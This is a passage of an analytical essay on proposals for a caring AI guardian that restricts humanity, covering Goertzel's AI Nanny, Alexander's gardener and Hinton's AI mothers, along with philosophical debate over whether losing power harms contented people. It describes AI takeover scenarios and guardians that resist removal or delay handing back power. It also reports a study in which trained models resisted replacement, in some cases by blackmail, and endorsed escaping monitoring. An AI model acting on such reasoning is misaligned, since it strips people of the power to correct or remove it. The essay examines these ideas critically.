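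This argument depends heavily on the risk staying constant. If the danger lasts only 200 years, until people have invented good protection, they have an 82% chance of surviving it without help. A caring AI might still restrict them for those 200 years, but it would have no reason to continue afterwards. The calculation also assumes that restrictions remove the whole risk. If they only halve it, the chance of surviving 1,000 years rises from 37% to 61%.

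### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom gives a reason to think the risk could rise sharply. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones are mixed blessings, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not yet drawn a black ball, which he puts down to luck, and it cannot put a ball back.

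Bostrom's main example starts with the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A nuclear bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom imagines that instead anyone could make a bomb by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. If governments closed the physics departments, some of the expelled students would work out why. Confiscating glass and batteries would also fail, because people would hide some. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the punishment. In a population of 8 billion, that is more than 8,000 people.

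The vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, nobody can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary widely. Devastation means at least the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP lasting over a decade. Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He describes four types of vulnerability:

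- **Type-1:** mass destruction becomes easy for individuals or small groups, as with the glass-and-metal bomb.
- **Type-2a:** powerful actors gain a strong incentive to cause destruction. This might have happened in the Cold War if either side could have wiped out the other's missiles by striking first.
- **Type-2b:** a great many people each gain by doing slight damage that adds up to devastation, as they might if the climate were several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide.
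- **Type-0:** a technology carries a hidden danger, and people acting with ordinary care set it off by accident.

Bostrom considers four ways to make such a world safe. Halting all technology would itself be an existential catastrophe, which he calls permanent stagnation. Changing people's motives would do little against Type-1 dangers, because a few attackers may be enough to destroy civilisation. He estimates that halving the number of people willing to do so might reduce this risk by only 5% or 10%. The remaining two options are extremely effective policing within states and strong global governance.

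To show what such policing might involve, he imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck. Its cameras and microphones send encrypted recordings to AI software, which passes anything suspicious to a human officer. The officer can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world GDP. Global governance would deal with states that refused to take part, since one unwatched laboratory could endanger everyone.

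Bostrom offers the hypothesis as one consideration in favour of such a system, though he does not conclude that anyone should build it. He warns that if a bad ideology captured a world government, it could be "game over for political progress". But he also points out that the system would have to exist before a catastrophe threatened, because there might be only hours or days of warning.

A superintelligence could provide both the policing and the governance. Bostrom thinks that having both would make it safe to continue research in most cases, so an AI able to watch everyone closely would have less need to restrict technology. An AI that kept dangerous technology out of people's hands could watch them less. Bostrom's argument supports suppressing only acts that a very large majority strongly condemns, which falls well short of justifying an AI that runs the whole of society.

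### Would control make people safer?

Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, calls the rough opposite of Bostrom's idea the "Friendly World Hypothesis". It holds that technologies that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable are extremely unlikely, even without much more policing. Nielsen long believed this implicitly but now has doubts. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Fire is almost unknown there, but once the inhabitants understand enough chemistry, they could set the whole surface alight with a little oxygen and a strong spark. An AI that feared such dangers would have a reason to restrict basic science as well as weapons. Nielsen hopes for a safer approach to research that keeps most of the benefits of liberal institutions, for example by taxing AI companies for the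 harms they cause.

*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues for more research instead of more control, on the grounds that dangerous technologies have antidotes. Cheap vaccines and better protective equipment, for example, could defeat an engineered plague. The situation is like an urn that contains only a black ball, representing a dangerous technology, and its antidote. If people draw one ball at a time, they have an even chance of drawing the black ball first, but if they draw both together they are safe. On this view, more researchers working faster would reduce the risk.

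The argument assumes that every danger has an antidote, but nobody knows whether that is true. Bostrom allows that destruction might still have the advantage over defense even after people have invented everything they can. An antidote may also take much longer to use than a weapon. Someone could post the recipe for a plague online in an afternoon, but vaccinating billions of people would take months.

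According to the same essay, a world state with Bostrom's powers would itself be a danger to humanity. The Mongol conquests may have killed more than 10% of the world's population, and the Khmer Rouge killed nearly 20% of Cambodia's. A global police state would have to crush its opponents to stay in power. This worry applies less to a superintelligence that is already secure, since it could ignore dissenters who cannot harm it.

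In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković argues that oppression also creates people who want destruction. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. A novel is weak evidence, but if the effect is real, a harsh guardian without perfect control would face more attackers than a mild one.

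Ćirković also proposes mapping possible technologies in advance, so that people can find the black balls and leave them in the urn. He compares this to a good mechanic knowing which parts of a car are likely to fail. A superintelligence could presumably draw a much better map than people could, which would weaken its case for restricting whole sciences to avoid a few discoveries.

Who decides what counts as protecting humanity is a political question. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, distinguish a threat, which is direct and looming, from a risk, which concerns the conditions that make future harm possible. Measures against risks can spread much further, because almost anything might contribute to some future harm. Hobson and Corry fear that a global security elite would pursue its own interests in humanity's name. Even if an AI guardian had no such interests, the people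 who set its objective would.

### Why a rival superintelligence is different

A guardian AI might be able to protect people from most weapons without confiscating the weapons, but it could not count on defeating another superintelligence. A rival of similar ability could look for ways around each defence, and could also remove the guardian. The guardian therefore has a reason to prevent rivals even if it restricts nothing else, and preventing them is the only goal of Tegmark's gatekeeper.

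The people who build a rival AI may not intend harm. Bostrom describes a race in which the leading developer must either launch its AI before it is safe or lose its lead to someone willing to take greater risks. If one careless developer succeeded, its AI could copy itself, and people might not have time to correct the mistake.

A ban on building AI would be harder to enforce than a ban on one kind of machine. In *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019) list what an authority might have to restrict: supercomputers, programmers, knowledge about building AI, chip factories, internet access and electricity. Chip factories are the scarcest of these, with about 200 in the world when they wrote. But closing them would leave existing computers in place, and those might already be enough to build AI. Turchin and his colleagues think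 an agency able to enforce a global ban would amount to a world government.

Human governments could attempt something narrower. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty that would limit the total computation used to train an AI. Its members would locate existing AI chips, track new ones and monitor their use. Monitoring chips is practical because advanced AI needs thousands of expensive, specialised ones. But if better methods halved the required computation every year, after ten years a developer could do with one chip what once took a thousand. The treaty would therefore also restrict some research.

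*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) catalogues 28 kinds of mechanism that governments could use to check whether people were complying with restrictions on AI research. The research that a treaty might prohibit includes work that threatens the checking system, so a ban on building AI could grow to cover studying how to get around the ban.

The draft treaty is meant to keep its limits on research narrow. A guardian looking thousands of years ahead would have more reason to widen them, because chips get cheaper and knowledge spreads. University courses and old textbooks on machine learning would teach people part of what they need to build a rival AI. Checking private research would mean looking inside homes and personal computers. In Bostrom's Panopticon, the tags would show the authorities what people typed, so they would not need to break anyone's encryption.

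An AI guardian might not need to suppress political activity to stay in control. If no vote could remove it and it controlled the chips needed for AI research, it might let a party campaign to legalise that research, and even win. People could still speak freely, but they could not carry out policies the guardian opposed.

The guardian might also leave classrooms alone if its lead were large enough, because it might then be able to contain a new AI running on a few home computers. Turchin and colleagues thought that home computers without a network connection probably could not support an advanced AI. The ban could then cover only large data centres. Its scope would depend on how much risk the guardian was willing to accept. If the chance of a dangerous rival emerging from a home computer were one in a million each year, the chance of at least one emerging over a million years would be about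 63%.

### Defending people instead of disarming them

A caring AI could give people vaccines, shelters and missile defences and let them keep their laboratories. Where this works, it is better than disarming people, because they get the safety and keep their freedom. It works badly against a weapon that can kill billions in a single use, because the defence would have to succeed every time. Defences also make people harder to dominate if they can operate them without the AI, but otherwise people remain in its custody.

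Spreading out into space would reduce the risk of human extinction. Suppose ten settlements on different worlds each have an independent 0.1% chance per year of destroying themselves. After 1,000 years, the chance that all ten have destroyed themselves is about 1%, compared with 63% for a single settlement. An AI concerned only with humanity's survival could therefore leave them all free. But on average about six of the ten would die out, and an AI that valued individual lives would find that hard to ignore.

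Spreading people across distant settlements protects them only from dangers that can't spread between settlements. A hostile superintelligence could travel from one to another, and a distant colony would be a good place to build one in secret. An AI that feared rivals would therefore have a reason to keep people close to home, even though this left them more exposed to other disasters.

A wise AI that cared about people might restrict them as little as a good government does, banning a few terrible things and leaving the rest to them. Bostrom's standard, under which authorities suppress acts that more than 99% of people strongly oppose, would lead to something like this. An AI that followed it would stop people from making plagues but would have to allow AI research as long as a substantial minority approved. A superintelligence would not be held back by enforcement costs or voters, as governments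 are, so its restraint would have to come from its objective.

Perhaps the best reason for an AI to leave people some power is that it could be wrong. Suppose that each year it has some chance of making a disastrous mistake that people could correct if they were still able to overrule it. Disarming them removes the risk that they destroy themselves, but it makes the AI's own mistakes permanent. If both risks are 0.1% a year, disarming people makes them no safer, and they lose their freedom. An AI unsure which risk was larger would have a reason to let people keep the power to overrule it. But an AI with mistaken values might also be mistaken about its own reliability, and if it were confident, it could conclude that it didn't need checking.

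### Good character and obedience

Giving an AI a good character might avoid the problem if a good agent would respect people's power to govern themselves. Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026), in *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, tested whether training a model to be virtuous makes it more or less willing to accept human control. They used constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and rewrites draft answers according to written principles, and developers then train a model on the rewritten answers.

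They wrote three constitutions. The Generic one asked for helpfulness and harmlessness. The Virtuous one, which drew on Aristotle's ethics, asked for honesty, justice and temperance, and for the pursuit of excellence, autonomy and a sense of self-worth. The Subordinate one drew on Aristotle's account of the "natural slave" and told the model to accept goals set by humans. They trained versions of Mistral-7B, a small model, on each constitution and repeated the main tests with larger models.

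In one test, the models said whether they would endorse 779 statements about matters such as gaining power, acquiring new abilities and escaping human monitoring. Virtuous models gave the largest number of risky answers, and Subordinate models gave by far the fewest. In other tests, the models played assistants in fictional organisations. A user pressed them to give up some power or resource, or they learned from an inbox that their employer planned to replace or restrict them. Virtuous models resisted more than Subordinate ones.

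The order reversed when the researchers tested whether users could get the models to help with weapons, cybercrime or harassment. Subordinate models were the easiest to misuse. Training a Generic model further on Virtuous examples made it more resistant to human control but no easier to misuse. Training it on Subordinate examples made it less resistant to control and easier to misuse.

Both obedient and virtuous superintelligences complicate the argument about restriction. An obedient one would not disarm people against their orders, but it might help whoever commands it build the weapons that make a guardian seem necessary. A virtuous one would be more likely to refuse, but also more likely to resist being overruled. Del Pinal and colleagues point out that their measure of existential risk covers dispositions, not goals. They suggest that virtuous superintelligences might decide to let people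 flourish, perhaps only in areas suited to human abilities, in which case people's flourishing "would not be entirely up to us".

The results depend heavily on how the researchers defined virtue and resistance. Their Virtuous constitution explicitly valued autonomy and self-worth, so it is not surprising that the models trained on it were less willing to give up control. The inbox test counted an assistant as acting against its employer's decision whether it asked the employer to reconsider or resorted to blackmail. A superintelligence that argued with people and then did as they decided would not threaten their self-government. None of the scenarios described in the study required a model to decide whether to take a dangerous technology away from people who wanted to keep it. A constitution that treated respect for other people's self-government as one of the main virtues might produce a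 model that let people switch it off but still refused to build the plague.

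## Proposals to build an AI guardian on purpose

Some people think humanity should build an AI guardian rather than wait to see whether one emerges. They want one either to gain time or because they see no other way to live alongside machines much smarter than people.

### Goertzel's AI Nanny

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel described the best-known plan in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011). He wanted to delay the Singularity, the point at which self-improving machines would start changing the world faster than people could follow. A machine he called the AI Nanny would keep things under control while people worked out how to go through the Singularity safely.

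Goertzel describes the Nanny as only mildly superhuman, though he suggests it might be as far above humans as humans are above apes. It would have access to surveillance systems across the world, and it would control a huge number of robots, along with robot factories, self-driving cars and the automated systems in buildings. It would choose whichever actions it calculated would best serve goals that its designers had programmed in. These goals would tell it to:

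- avoid changing its goals or rapidly raising its own intelligence
- hand over control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years
- help abolish disease, involuntary death and shortages of things like food, water and housing
- prevent the development of technologies that would threaten its other goals
- avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them in advance
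- stay open to thoughtful people's suggestions that it might be misinterpreting its goals.

Like Bostrom, Goertzel expects technology to let small groups do more and more damage. He doubts that governments could monitor all of it, and he thinks nobody can halt technological progress. He dislikes his own proposal for an AI Nanny, writing that he hates bosses and anything else that restricts his freedom, but he compares the Nanny to government, which he also finds odious but necessary.

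While the Nanny ruled, the outcome would pass all three tests for being custodial. People would be safe, the AI would be trying to keep them safe, and they could not remove it. They could make suggestions, which the Nanny could accept or reject. The rule about majorities would give people some influence, but the Nanny would have to predict what a majority would oppose, and if it predicted wrongly, it could override a real majority.

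Goertzel's *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012) allows for two versions of the nanny, one that delays the Singularity until people understand how to bring it about well and one that prevents it forever. His 2011 essay supports only the temporary version, since one of its premises is that a permanent or very long ban on new technology would be undesirable. Someone who thought no superintelligence could ever be safe might prefer the permanent version.

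A temporary Nanny could also become permanent in stages. If the hard problems were still unsolved after 200 years, Goertzel says, one obvious possibility would be to launch the Nanny again for another couple of centuries. If each 200-year term had a 90% chance of being renewed, the Nanny would rule for 2,000 years on average.

### Would a Nanny be easier to build?

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected to the Nanny AI proposal in a 2012 paper, *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*. According to the Nanny AI entry on GreaterWrong, a mirror of LessWrong, they suggested that programming a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of programming a friendly superintelligence. The Nanny is supposed to give people time to solve those problems, so if Muehlhauser and Salamon are right, nobody could safely build one until most of that work was already done.

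Goertzel thinks a Nanny would be much easier to build than a superintelligence that repeatedly redesigns itself. Keeping such an AI's goals fixed raises difficult philosophical and technical problems, and he believes that creating something vastly smarter than its makers involves uncertainty that no amount of work could remove. He calls the Nanny "merely" a very difficult, very large engineering project, which people could perhaps finish in a couple of decades with an effort like the Manhattan Project.

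He is right that the Nanny avoids one large problem, because it isn't supposed to improve itself quickly. But slow improvement adds up over two centuries. An AI that became 1% more capable every year would end up about seven times as capable, and at 2% a year, more than 50 times as capable.

The Nanny would still need to be given the right goals. Someone would have to define "involuntary death", for example, and say whether it covers a climber who falls. The same question would arise for a friendly superintelligence, and the Nanny would need the right answer before it took control of the robots. Goertzel admits there is no perfect way to specify the goals. He relies on the Nanny being open to correction, but accepts that it could misinterpret that goal too.

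The difficulty of building a guardian also depends on the type of AI. Goertzel expected the first advanced systems to have goals explicitly written by their designers, as in OpenCog, which he cites. He conceded that turning an AI into a Nanny might be a more serious problem if it closely imitated the brain and its designers had a weak understanding of how it worked. Today's leading systems are neural networks that acquire their behaviour through training, and developers can't simply inspect them to find their objectives. These systems are closer to the case that worried him, so Muehlhauser and Salamon's objection is stronger now than when they made it.

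### Who decides when the Nanny leaves?

Goertzel chose the word "nanny" because a nanny watches over children while they grow up and then leaves. But a nanny works for the parents, who decide when the children no longer need her. Nobody would employ the AI Nanny once it was in charge, so its rule would have to end on a fixed date or when somebody judged that it should.

A fixed date for ending the guardian's control leaves the least room for argument. Goertzel calls his figure of 200 years somewhat arbitrary. If people learned to build a friendly superintelligence after 20 years, they would have to wait another 180, but he doesn't think this matters much because they would be having a pretty good time and wouldn't be dying. If they still hadn't learned after 200 years, keeping to the date would mean giving control to an AI that nobody had good reason to trust.

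The Nanny could instead leave once people met some condition, such as knowing how to build a safe superintelligence. Suppose the Nanny decides when they have met it. It estimates that a handover this year has a 5% chance of killing everyone, and that another year of research would cut the chance to 4.9%. Waiting a year then saves 8 million lives on average, with 8 billion people alive. Waiting does almost no harm by the Nanny's own goals, since people are healthy and have what they need. The following year it does the same calculation and waits again. It would leave only when the risk had nearly stopped falling, or if its goals counted each extra year of its rule as a loss.

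Goertzel responds to the worry that the Nanny might become a dictator by arguing that "power corrupts" describes human psychology, and that an AI built to pursue certain goals has no reason to swap them for selfish ones. This is a good answer to the fear of a greedy Nanny, but a conscientious one could be just as hard to remove. It would keep all its original goals and find that protecting people conflicted with giving up control, and Goertzel's list of goals doesn't say which comes first.

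A guardian that thought people were unready would step down only if its duty to do so were a rule it couldn't weigh against their safety. Democracies ask something similar of a president who loses an election and sincerely believes the winner will be a disaster. The rule would sometimes make the guardian leave when staying was safer, so its designers would be tempted to add an exception for emergencies, but the guardian would then decide what counted as an emergency.

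People could decide instead, perhaps by voting. After 200 years, though, the voters would come from about the eighth generation to live under the Nanny. Its teacher robots might have educated them, and none would have experience running the world without it. If a strong majority opposed the handover, the rule about majorities would count against it.

The designers could give the Nanny hardware that stops working on a set date, which would take the decision away from it. But they would have to exempt that hardware from its duty to prevent technologies that threaten its goals, or it would have a reason to replace the hardware.

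Even if Goertzel's Nanny handed over control on time, people might not get their power back. Control would go to a more intelligent AI, and people would regain a say only if they had learned to build an AI that gave them one. They would have to do that research under the Nanny's supervision, and the Nanny would decide which experiments were too dangerous.

Goertzel also considers what would happen if someone noticed a fatal flaw in the plan soon after launch, when nobody could undo it, and answers only "Oops."

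### Weaker guardians and a human one

Alexey Turchin, a researcher on global risks, agrees that the world may need a temporary guardian but thinks Goertzel's would be too intelligent to control easily. In *First human upload as AI Nanny*, he suggests a simpler guardian based on an upload, a computer copy of a particular person's mind. He expects an upload to be less risky than an artificial mind because it would differ less from people. The guardian could act as the operating system for most computers, watch the world through them and stop attackers before they act.

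Turchin and colleagues call such an upload an "AI king". It would get most of its power from running on fast hardware, without having to redesign itself. But "power corrupts" may well apply to a copy of a human, a problem Goertzel thought his Nanny would avoid. A mind running a thousand times faster than ours would also experience a 200-year term as 200,000 years, and nobody knows how that would affect a person.

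Turchin considers an upload unlikely to arrive in time, because the technology for copying minds is behind the technology for building them. He thinks a more plausible substitute would be either a working model of a human mind that doesn't copy anyone's brain, or a group of people with powerful narrow AI, which does particular tasks well but lacks general intelligence. If the group stayed in charge, the result would be a surveillance state run by humans, which people might be able to overthrow.

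Narrow AI could also do the policing. Turchin and colleagues place this on a scale of four possible Nannies:

1. a surveillance network with little intelligence of its own, which enforces a ban on self-improving AI
2. a large neural network, built by an international project, that relies on stored knowledge more than on reasoning
3. an "AI police" of many narrow systems that look for dangerous AI
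4. Goertzel's superintelligent Nanny.

They expect the fourth to be as hard to control as any other strong AI. They hope a system can be strong enough to police research but weak enough for people to control. For the second type, they suggest using many opaque modules so that it couldn't easily improve itself, and making it too big to escape onto the internet. Opacity might not prevent self-improvement, because developers regularly improve networks they don't fully understand by training them further, and an AI might do the same. Opacity would also make it harder for people to check what the guardian was doing.

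These Nannies are one type of "global" solution, which aims to make every AI on Earth safe instead of just one. Turchin and colleagues sort global solutions by how many advanced AIs would eventually exist. The world could prevent AI altogether, let one AI stop all others, rely on many AIs to restrain each other, or merge humans with AI. A single guardian would concentrate power the most. With many AIs, people's safety would depend on a balance of power that they might have little ability to influence.

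The classification also includes a scale of outcomes for people. Turchin and colleagues reject a future in which the last humans survive in something like a zoo. They accept one in which civilisation continues much as it is now, with AI curing diseases and preventing crime. They think this would probably involve a kind of Nanny. Their scale measures wellbeing, so it doesn't distinguish a society that could dismiss its Nanny from one that couldn't.

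Turchin and colleagues have serious doubts about how any guardian would come to power. A peaceful route probably requires a world government, which they consider unlikely under current conditions, although a spectacular AI accident might persuade countries to give up some sovereignty. The violent route could start a war before the guardian existed. If one country planned an AI to shut down every other country's AI, its rivals might launch a nuclear strike to stop it. They compare this to the strategist Herman Kahn's argument that merely building a doomsday bomb could be more provocative than a nuclear attack. They also worry that it may be too late for a single international project, because so many companies already have their own AI projects.

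### The gardener

Others want a permanent guardian. The writer Scott Alexander gives the best-known argument for one in his essay "Meditations on Moloch", where Moloch stands for uncoordinated competition. He argues that competition rewards whatever brings power. Because goodness and power are different things, competitors will keep finding chances to gain some power by giving up something they value. Those who refuse fall behind, and eventually only the pursuit of power is left. Alexander's answer is to "install a Gardener over the entire universe who optimizes for human values."

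Suppose two societies start out equal. One grows by 2% a year, while the other grows by 1.8% because it spends more time on art and caring for the old. After 1,000 years the faster one is about seven times as large, and after 5,000 years it is about 18,000 times as large. The slower society is still far richer than when it started. It loses what it values only if the larger one takes its land or forces it to compete, and a gardener would prevent both.

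In an essay from his series "Otherness and control in the age of AGI", the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that the argument depends on several open questions, including how much of a disadvantage goodness is and how well agents smarter than humans would coordinate without a ruler. Some agents also have little reason to fight for everything, because extra resources soon stop being useful to them or because their goals end at a certain date. Alexander seems less certain in places, remarking that goodness has somehow survived so far.

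Alexander acknowledges that perfect coordination by someone who sees everything risks a Stalin, while complete freedom from central authority leaves people stuck in every competitive trap. He calls this a really hard problem, but Carlsmith concludes that Alexander chooses the gardener and accepts a substantial risk of Stalin.

Carlsmith's deeper concern is that the gardener closely resembles the AI it is supposed to protect us from. People fear a superintelligence that wants to control the universe and use everything in it for its own goals. The gardener also wants to control the universe, and the argument for it relies on its goals being the right ones. Carlsmith is sympathetic to much of this thinking and agrees that power can do good. But he notes that people have learned to distrust those who seek power, partly from the twentieth century's dictators, and that rights and checks and balances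 grew partly out of such lessons. These lessons are easy to overlook in a theory that includes only agents with different goals competing for resources.

A defender might reply that planned economies failed because the planners were ignorant and weak, and a superintelligence would be neither. That would make the gardener better at carrying out its plan, but it wouldn't settle whose values the plan should serve. Alexander's argument also supports less than he proposes, because ending a destructive race takes only an authority that can enforce rules against racing, such as an elected world government, and it need not optimise anything else. The gardener's supporters could answer that competition would erode any value the rules didn't cover, including the voters' control over their government. The strength of that answer depends on how uncompetitive goodness is, which Carlsmith leaves open.

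### Hinton's AI mothers

Geoffrey Hinton, who received the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, proposed a gentler guardian at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025. He expects any smart AI agent to develop two subgoals, staying alive and gaining more control (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). He doubts that people could dominate such a system and said, "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me." He wants developers to give it "maternal instincts" because the only example he knows of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother.

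In a December 2025 interview, Hinton said that technology leaders would probably resist the idea of AI mothers because they assume humans must stay in charge, and he argued that only other AI mothers could restrain one that went wrong (Zhao, 2025, *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*). At the Starmus festival in Tenerife in October 2026, he addressed the worry that an AI able to rewrite its own code might delete its concern for people. He answered that a mother may wish she could sleep through her baby's crying, but she wouldn't want to lose the instinct that wakes her, because she knows the baby would suffer (Magdaleno, 2026, *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre*).

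An agent generally has reason to keep its objective unaltered, even if its care for people is slightly wrong. A mother AI that valued people's safety but gave no weight to their freedom would have the same reason to keep its values as one whose values were entirely right.

Hinton's comparison also stretches the word "control". A baby's cry can get its mother out of bed, but she decides where they live, what the baby eats and when it sees a doctor. The baby influences her only because she cares, and it couldn't overrule her if she stopped. In Hinton's future, a caring superintelligence would respond to people's distress, but they couldn't dismiss it, which is a custodial outcome. He presents this as an advantage, on the grounds that people can dismiss an assistant but not their mother (Boran, 2026, *AI's 'maternal instinct' reveals a narrow view of gender roles*).

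The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, a longtime friend of Hinton's, disagreed with him at the same conference. In a CNN report carried by ABC17 News, she said his proposal was the wrong way to frame the question and called for "human-centered AI that preserves human dignity and human agency". Her objection matters because a baby, however well cared for, lacks an adult's standing and power. But in these remarks Li doesn't explain how people could keep their agency once machines were far smarter than them, a problem Hinton thinks nobody else has solved. Hinton could reply that extinction would also end human agency, but this works only if the choice is between an AI mother and extinction, and Li rejects that choice.

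In Boran's account, the philosopher Paul Thagard objects that human maternal instincts depend on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers don't have. Boran concludes that machines can at best simulate caring, which doesn't guarantee how they will behave when their incentives change. She also thinks the idea of maternal AI is sexist and distracts from holding the few companies that build AI accountable.

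An AI wouldn't need hormones to behave protectively, any more than a plane needs feathers to fly, but the behaviour might not last. Human mothers who neglected their babies tended to leave fewer descendants, so evolution kept mothers attentive. An AI that neglected people would not be selected against in this way. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) supports this concern with an evolutionary model. In the model, AIs can benefit from treating people well while they depend on people to restore them after failures. Once people lift their restrictions on the AIs, that good behaviour can erode, and sufficiently independent AIs can keep multiplying as the human population shrinks.

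Some critics doubt that maternal instinct exists, which Harrison Dupré raises as a problem for Hinton in *The “Godfather of AI” Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*. Their doubt could also help Hinton, because if parents mostly learn to care for their children, a machine might learn to care for people.

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) tested a small version of the proposal. In a simulated world, people called Anna and Béla sometimes get thirsty and ask for water. A neural network has two steps to bring it, but it earns a reward for doing its own task, and the water may be poisoned. During training, a "mother" network judged the actions this "child" network proposed and taught it to score how acceptable each one was for the person affected. After the mother was removed, a veto restricted the child to actions that scored at least 0.5 out of 1, or to the highest-scoring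 ones if none did.

With this veto, no increase in the child's own reward could make it worth leaving someone thirsty when it could safely help. Balogh also analysed a softer rule that multiplied the appeal of harmful actions by a small number, but a large enough reward would overcome it. In the experiments, networks with the full protection did no avoidable harm in 486 episodes.

This shows that care can outlast the teacher in a very simple world, provided something protects both the veto and the way the network learns. Balogh has no general result on whether the child would choose to keep that protection, as Hinton expects a mother to. Balogh also fixed the list of harms, such as thirst and poisoning, before any learning began. Anna can ask for water, but she can't add to the list.

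Balogh's version reverses Hinton's roles by making the network the child, which may eventually learn things its mother never knew. Real mothers raise their children to become independent, but Hinton's comparison covers only infancy. Hinton wrote on a slide at a Toronto conference that AI should want humans "to realize their full but rather limited potential", according to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*. An AI with that aim might encourage people to learn, invent and govern their own towns. But if it had already decided that their potential was limited, it might never think them ready to govern themselves without it.

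Human mothers, too, often think their children aren't ready to leave home, but at eighteen the children can go anyway because the law allows it and they can earn a living. Under Hinton's AI mother, humans would have neither the legal right to leave nor a way to earn a living unless the AI provided it.

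## Whether losing power is a harm when people are safe and content

If developers built a guardian like Hinton's AI mother, and it worked as intended and people enjoyed living under it, critics of custodial outcomes would have to explain what those people had lost.

### One contented life

Marta repairs boats in a harbour town. She loves her husband, sees her friends most evenings and is proud of her work. An AI keeps her healthy and supplies the town with food and electricity. It also decides how large the town may grow, what the schools teach and which research people may do, and nobody can overrule it. Marta knows this, has never lived any other way and doesn't mind.

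Philosophers use "wellbeing" to mean how good a life is for the person living it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes the main theories, which lead to different conclusions about Marta.

According to hedonism, a person's wellbeing is the balance of pleasure over pain in their life. On this view, Marta is no worse off if she enjoys her life as much as she would in a self-governing town. A hedonist could object to the AI only if it made people's lives less pleasant, for example by leaving them bored.

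According to desire theories, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. Marta doesn't want a say, so lacking one doesn't make her life worse. But she might want one if she knew what it was like. The encyclopedia gives the example of an orphan who has trained as a monk since early childhood. He could leave to become a cook or a gardener, but he stays because he has no idea what those lives would be like. He might have been better off if he had left.

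Some desire theorists therefore define the best life as the one a person would want if she were fully informed. Marta's life may fall short of that, but giving her a vote wouldn't improve it, because on a desire theory people benefit only from getting things they actually want. Someone would first have to make her want a vote, perhaps by teaching her how other societies governed themselves. If she came to want one and the AI still refused, she would be worse off than before. An AI that measured wellbeing by satisfied desires would have a reason to keep schools from teaching that history.

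According to objective list theories, some things are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. The usual examples are knowledge and friendship, and some philosophers add autonomy, which means living one's own life in an informed and reflective way. On these theories, Marta's life could be missing something, but perhaps not much. She chose her husband, her trade and her friends. She lacks influence over the rules, but a list could include personal autonomy without including that. On a hybrid theory, the goods on the list benefit only people who enjoy or want them, so Marta would lose nothing by having no vote as long as she didn't care about having one.

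To show that the AI harms Marta, a critic needs a list of what is good for people that includes a share in governing, and a reason to think this share is good for someone who doesn't want it. People often call such lists elitist, because making one means telling others what is good for them. This objection is awkward for critics of the AI, who accuse it of the same thing. They can reply that believing something is good for Marta doesn't commit them to forcing it on her.

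They can also argue that the AI wrongs Marta without harming her. If a stranger secretly reads your diary and nothing comes of it, your life may go exactly as well as before, but the stranger has still done something wrong.

### What the experience machine shows

The best-known argument that contentment isn't enough is the philosopher Robert Nozick's *The Experience Machine* (1974). Nozick imagines a machine that stimulates your brain so that you think you are writing a great novel or making a friend, while you are really floating in a tank. You can choose a lifetime of experiences in advance, and once inside you won't know that they aren't real.

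Nozick thinks it would be a mistake to plug into the experience machine. His first reason, as set out in Hauptli's (2013) *Lecture Supplement on Robert Nozick's "The Experience Machine"*, is that we want to do certain things, not just experience doing them. His second is that we want to be a certain kind of person. His third, quoted in the University of Notre Dame's *The Experience Machine*, is that everything inside the machine would be a human invention, so anyone who plugged in would lose the chance of contact with a deeper reality.

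Little of this applies to Marta, because she really repairs the boats and her husband really loves her. The third reason applies in part, because the AI limits what she and her neighbours may investigate, but the sea and the stars are still real. The argument is much stronger against Tegmark's happiness factory, where an AI keeps people content with drugs and virtual reality.

If Nozick is right, though, a life's goodness doesn't depend only on how it feels from the inside, so Marta's contentment doesn't show that she has lost nothing. Self-government may or may not be one of the other things that matter. According to *Nozick's Experience Machine*, Nozick introduced the machine straight after asking what matters in animals besides their felt experiences, a question that also arises for a well-kept pet.

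Experiments have cast doubt on how far people's reactions to the experience machine support Nozick. One reason, Weijers (2014) argues in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, is that people tend to favour the life they already have. Hedonists can also reply, without relying on experiments, that people who chase pleasure directly tend to get less of it, so believing that other things matter in themselves may be useful even if only pleasure matters in itself.

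A hedonist could explain the wish for power in the same way. People with a say in government have usually been safer from rulers who might rob or kill them, so we may have learned to value having a say for its own sake. If so, our unease about Marta might be a habit suited to life under untrustworthy rulers. This is hard to test, because no ruler in history has been both all-powerful and completely trustworthy.

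### The master who never interferes

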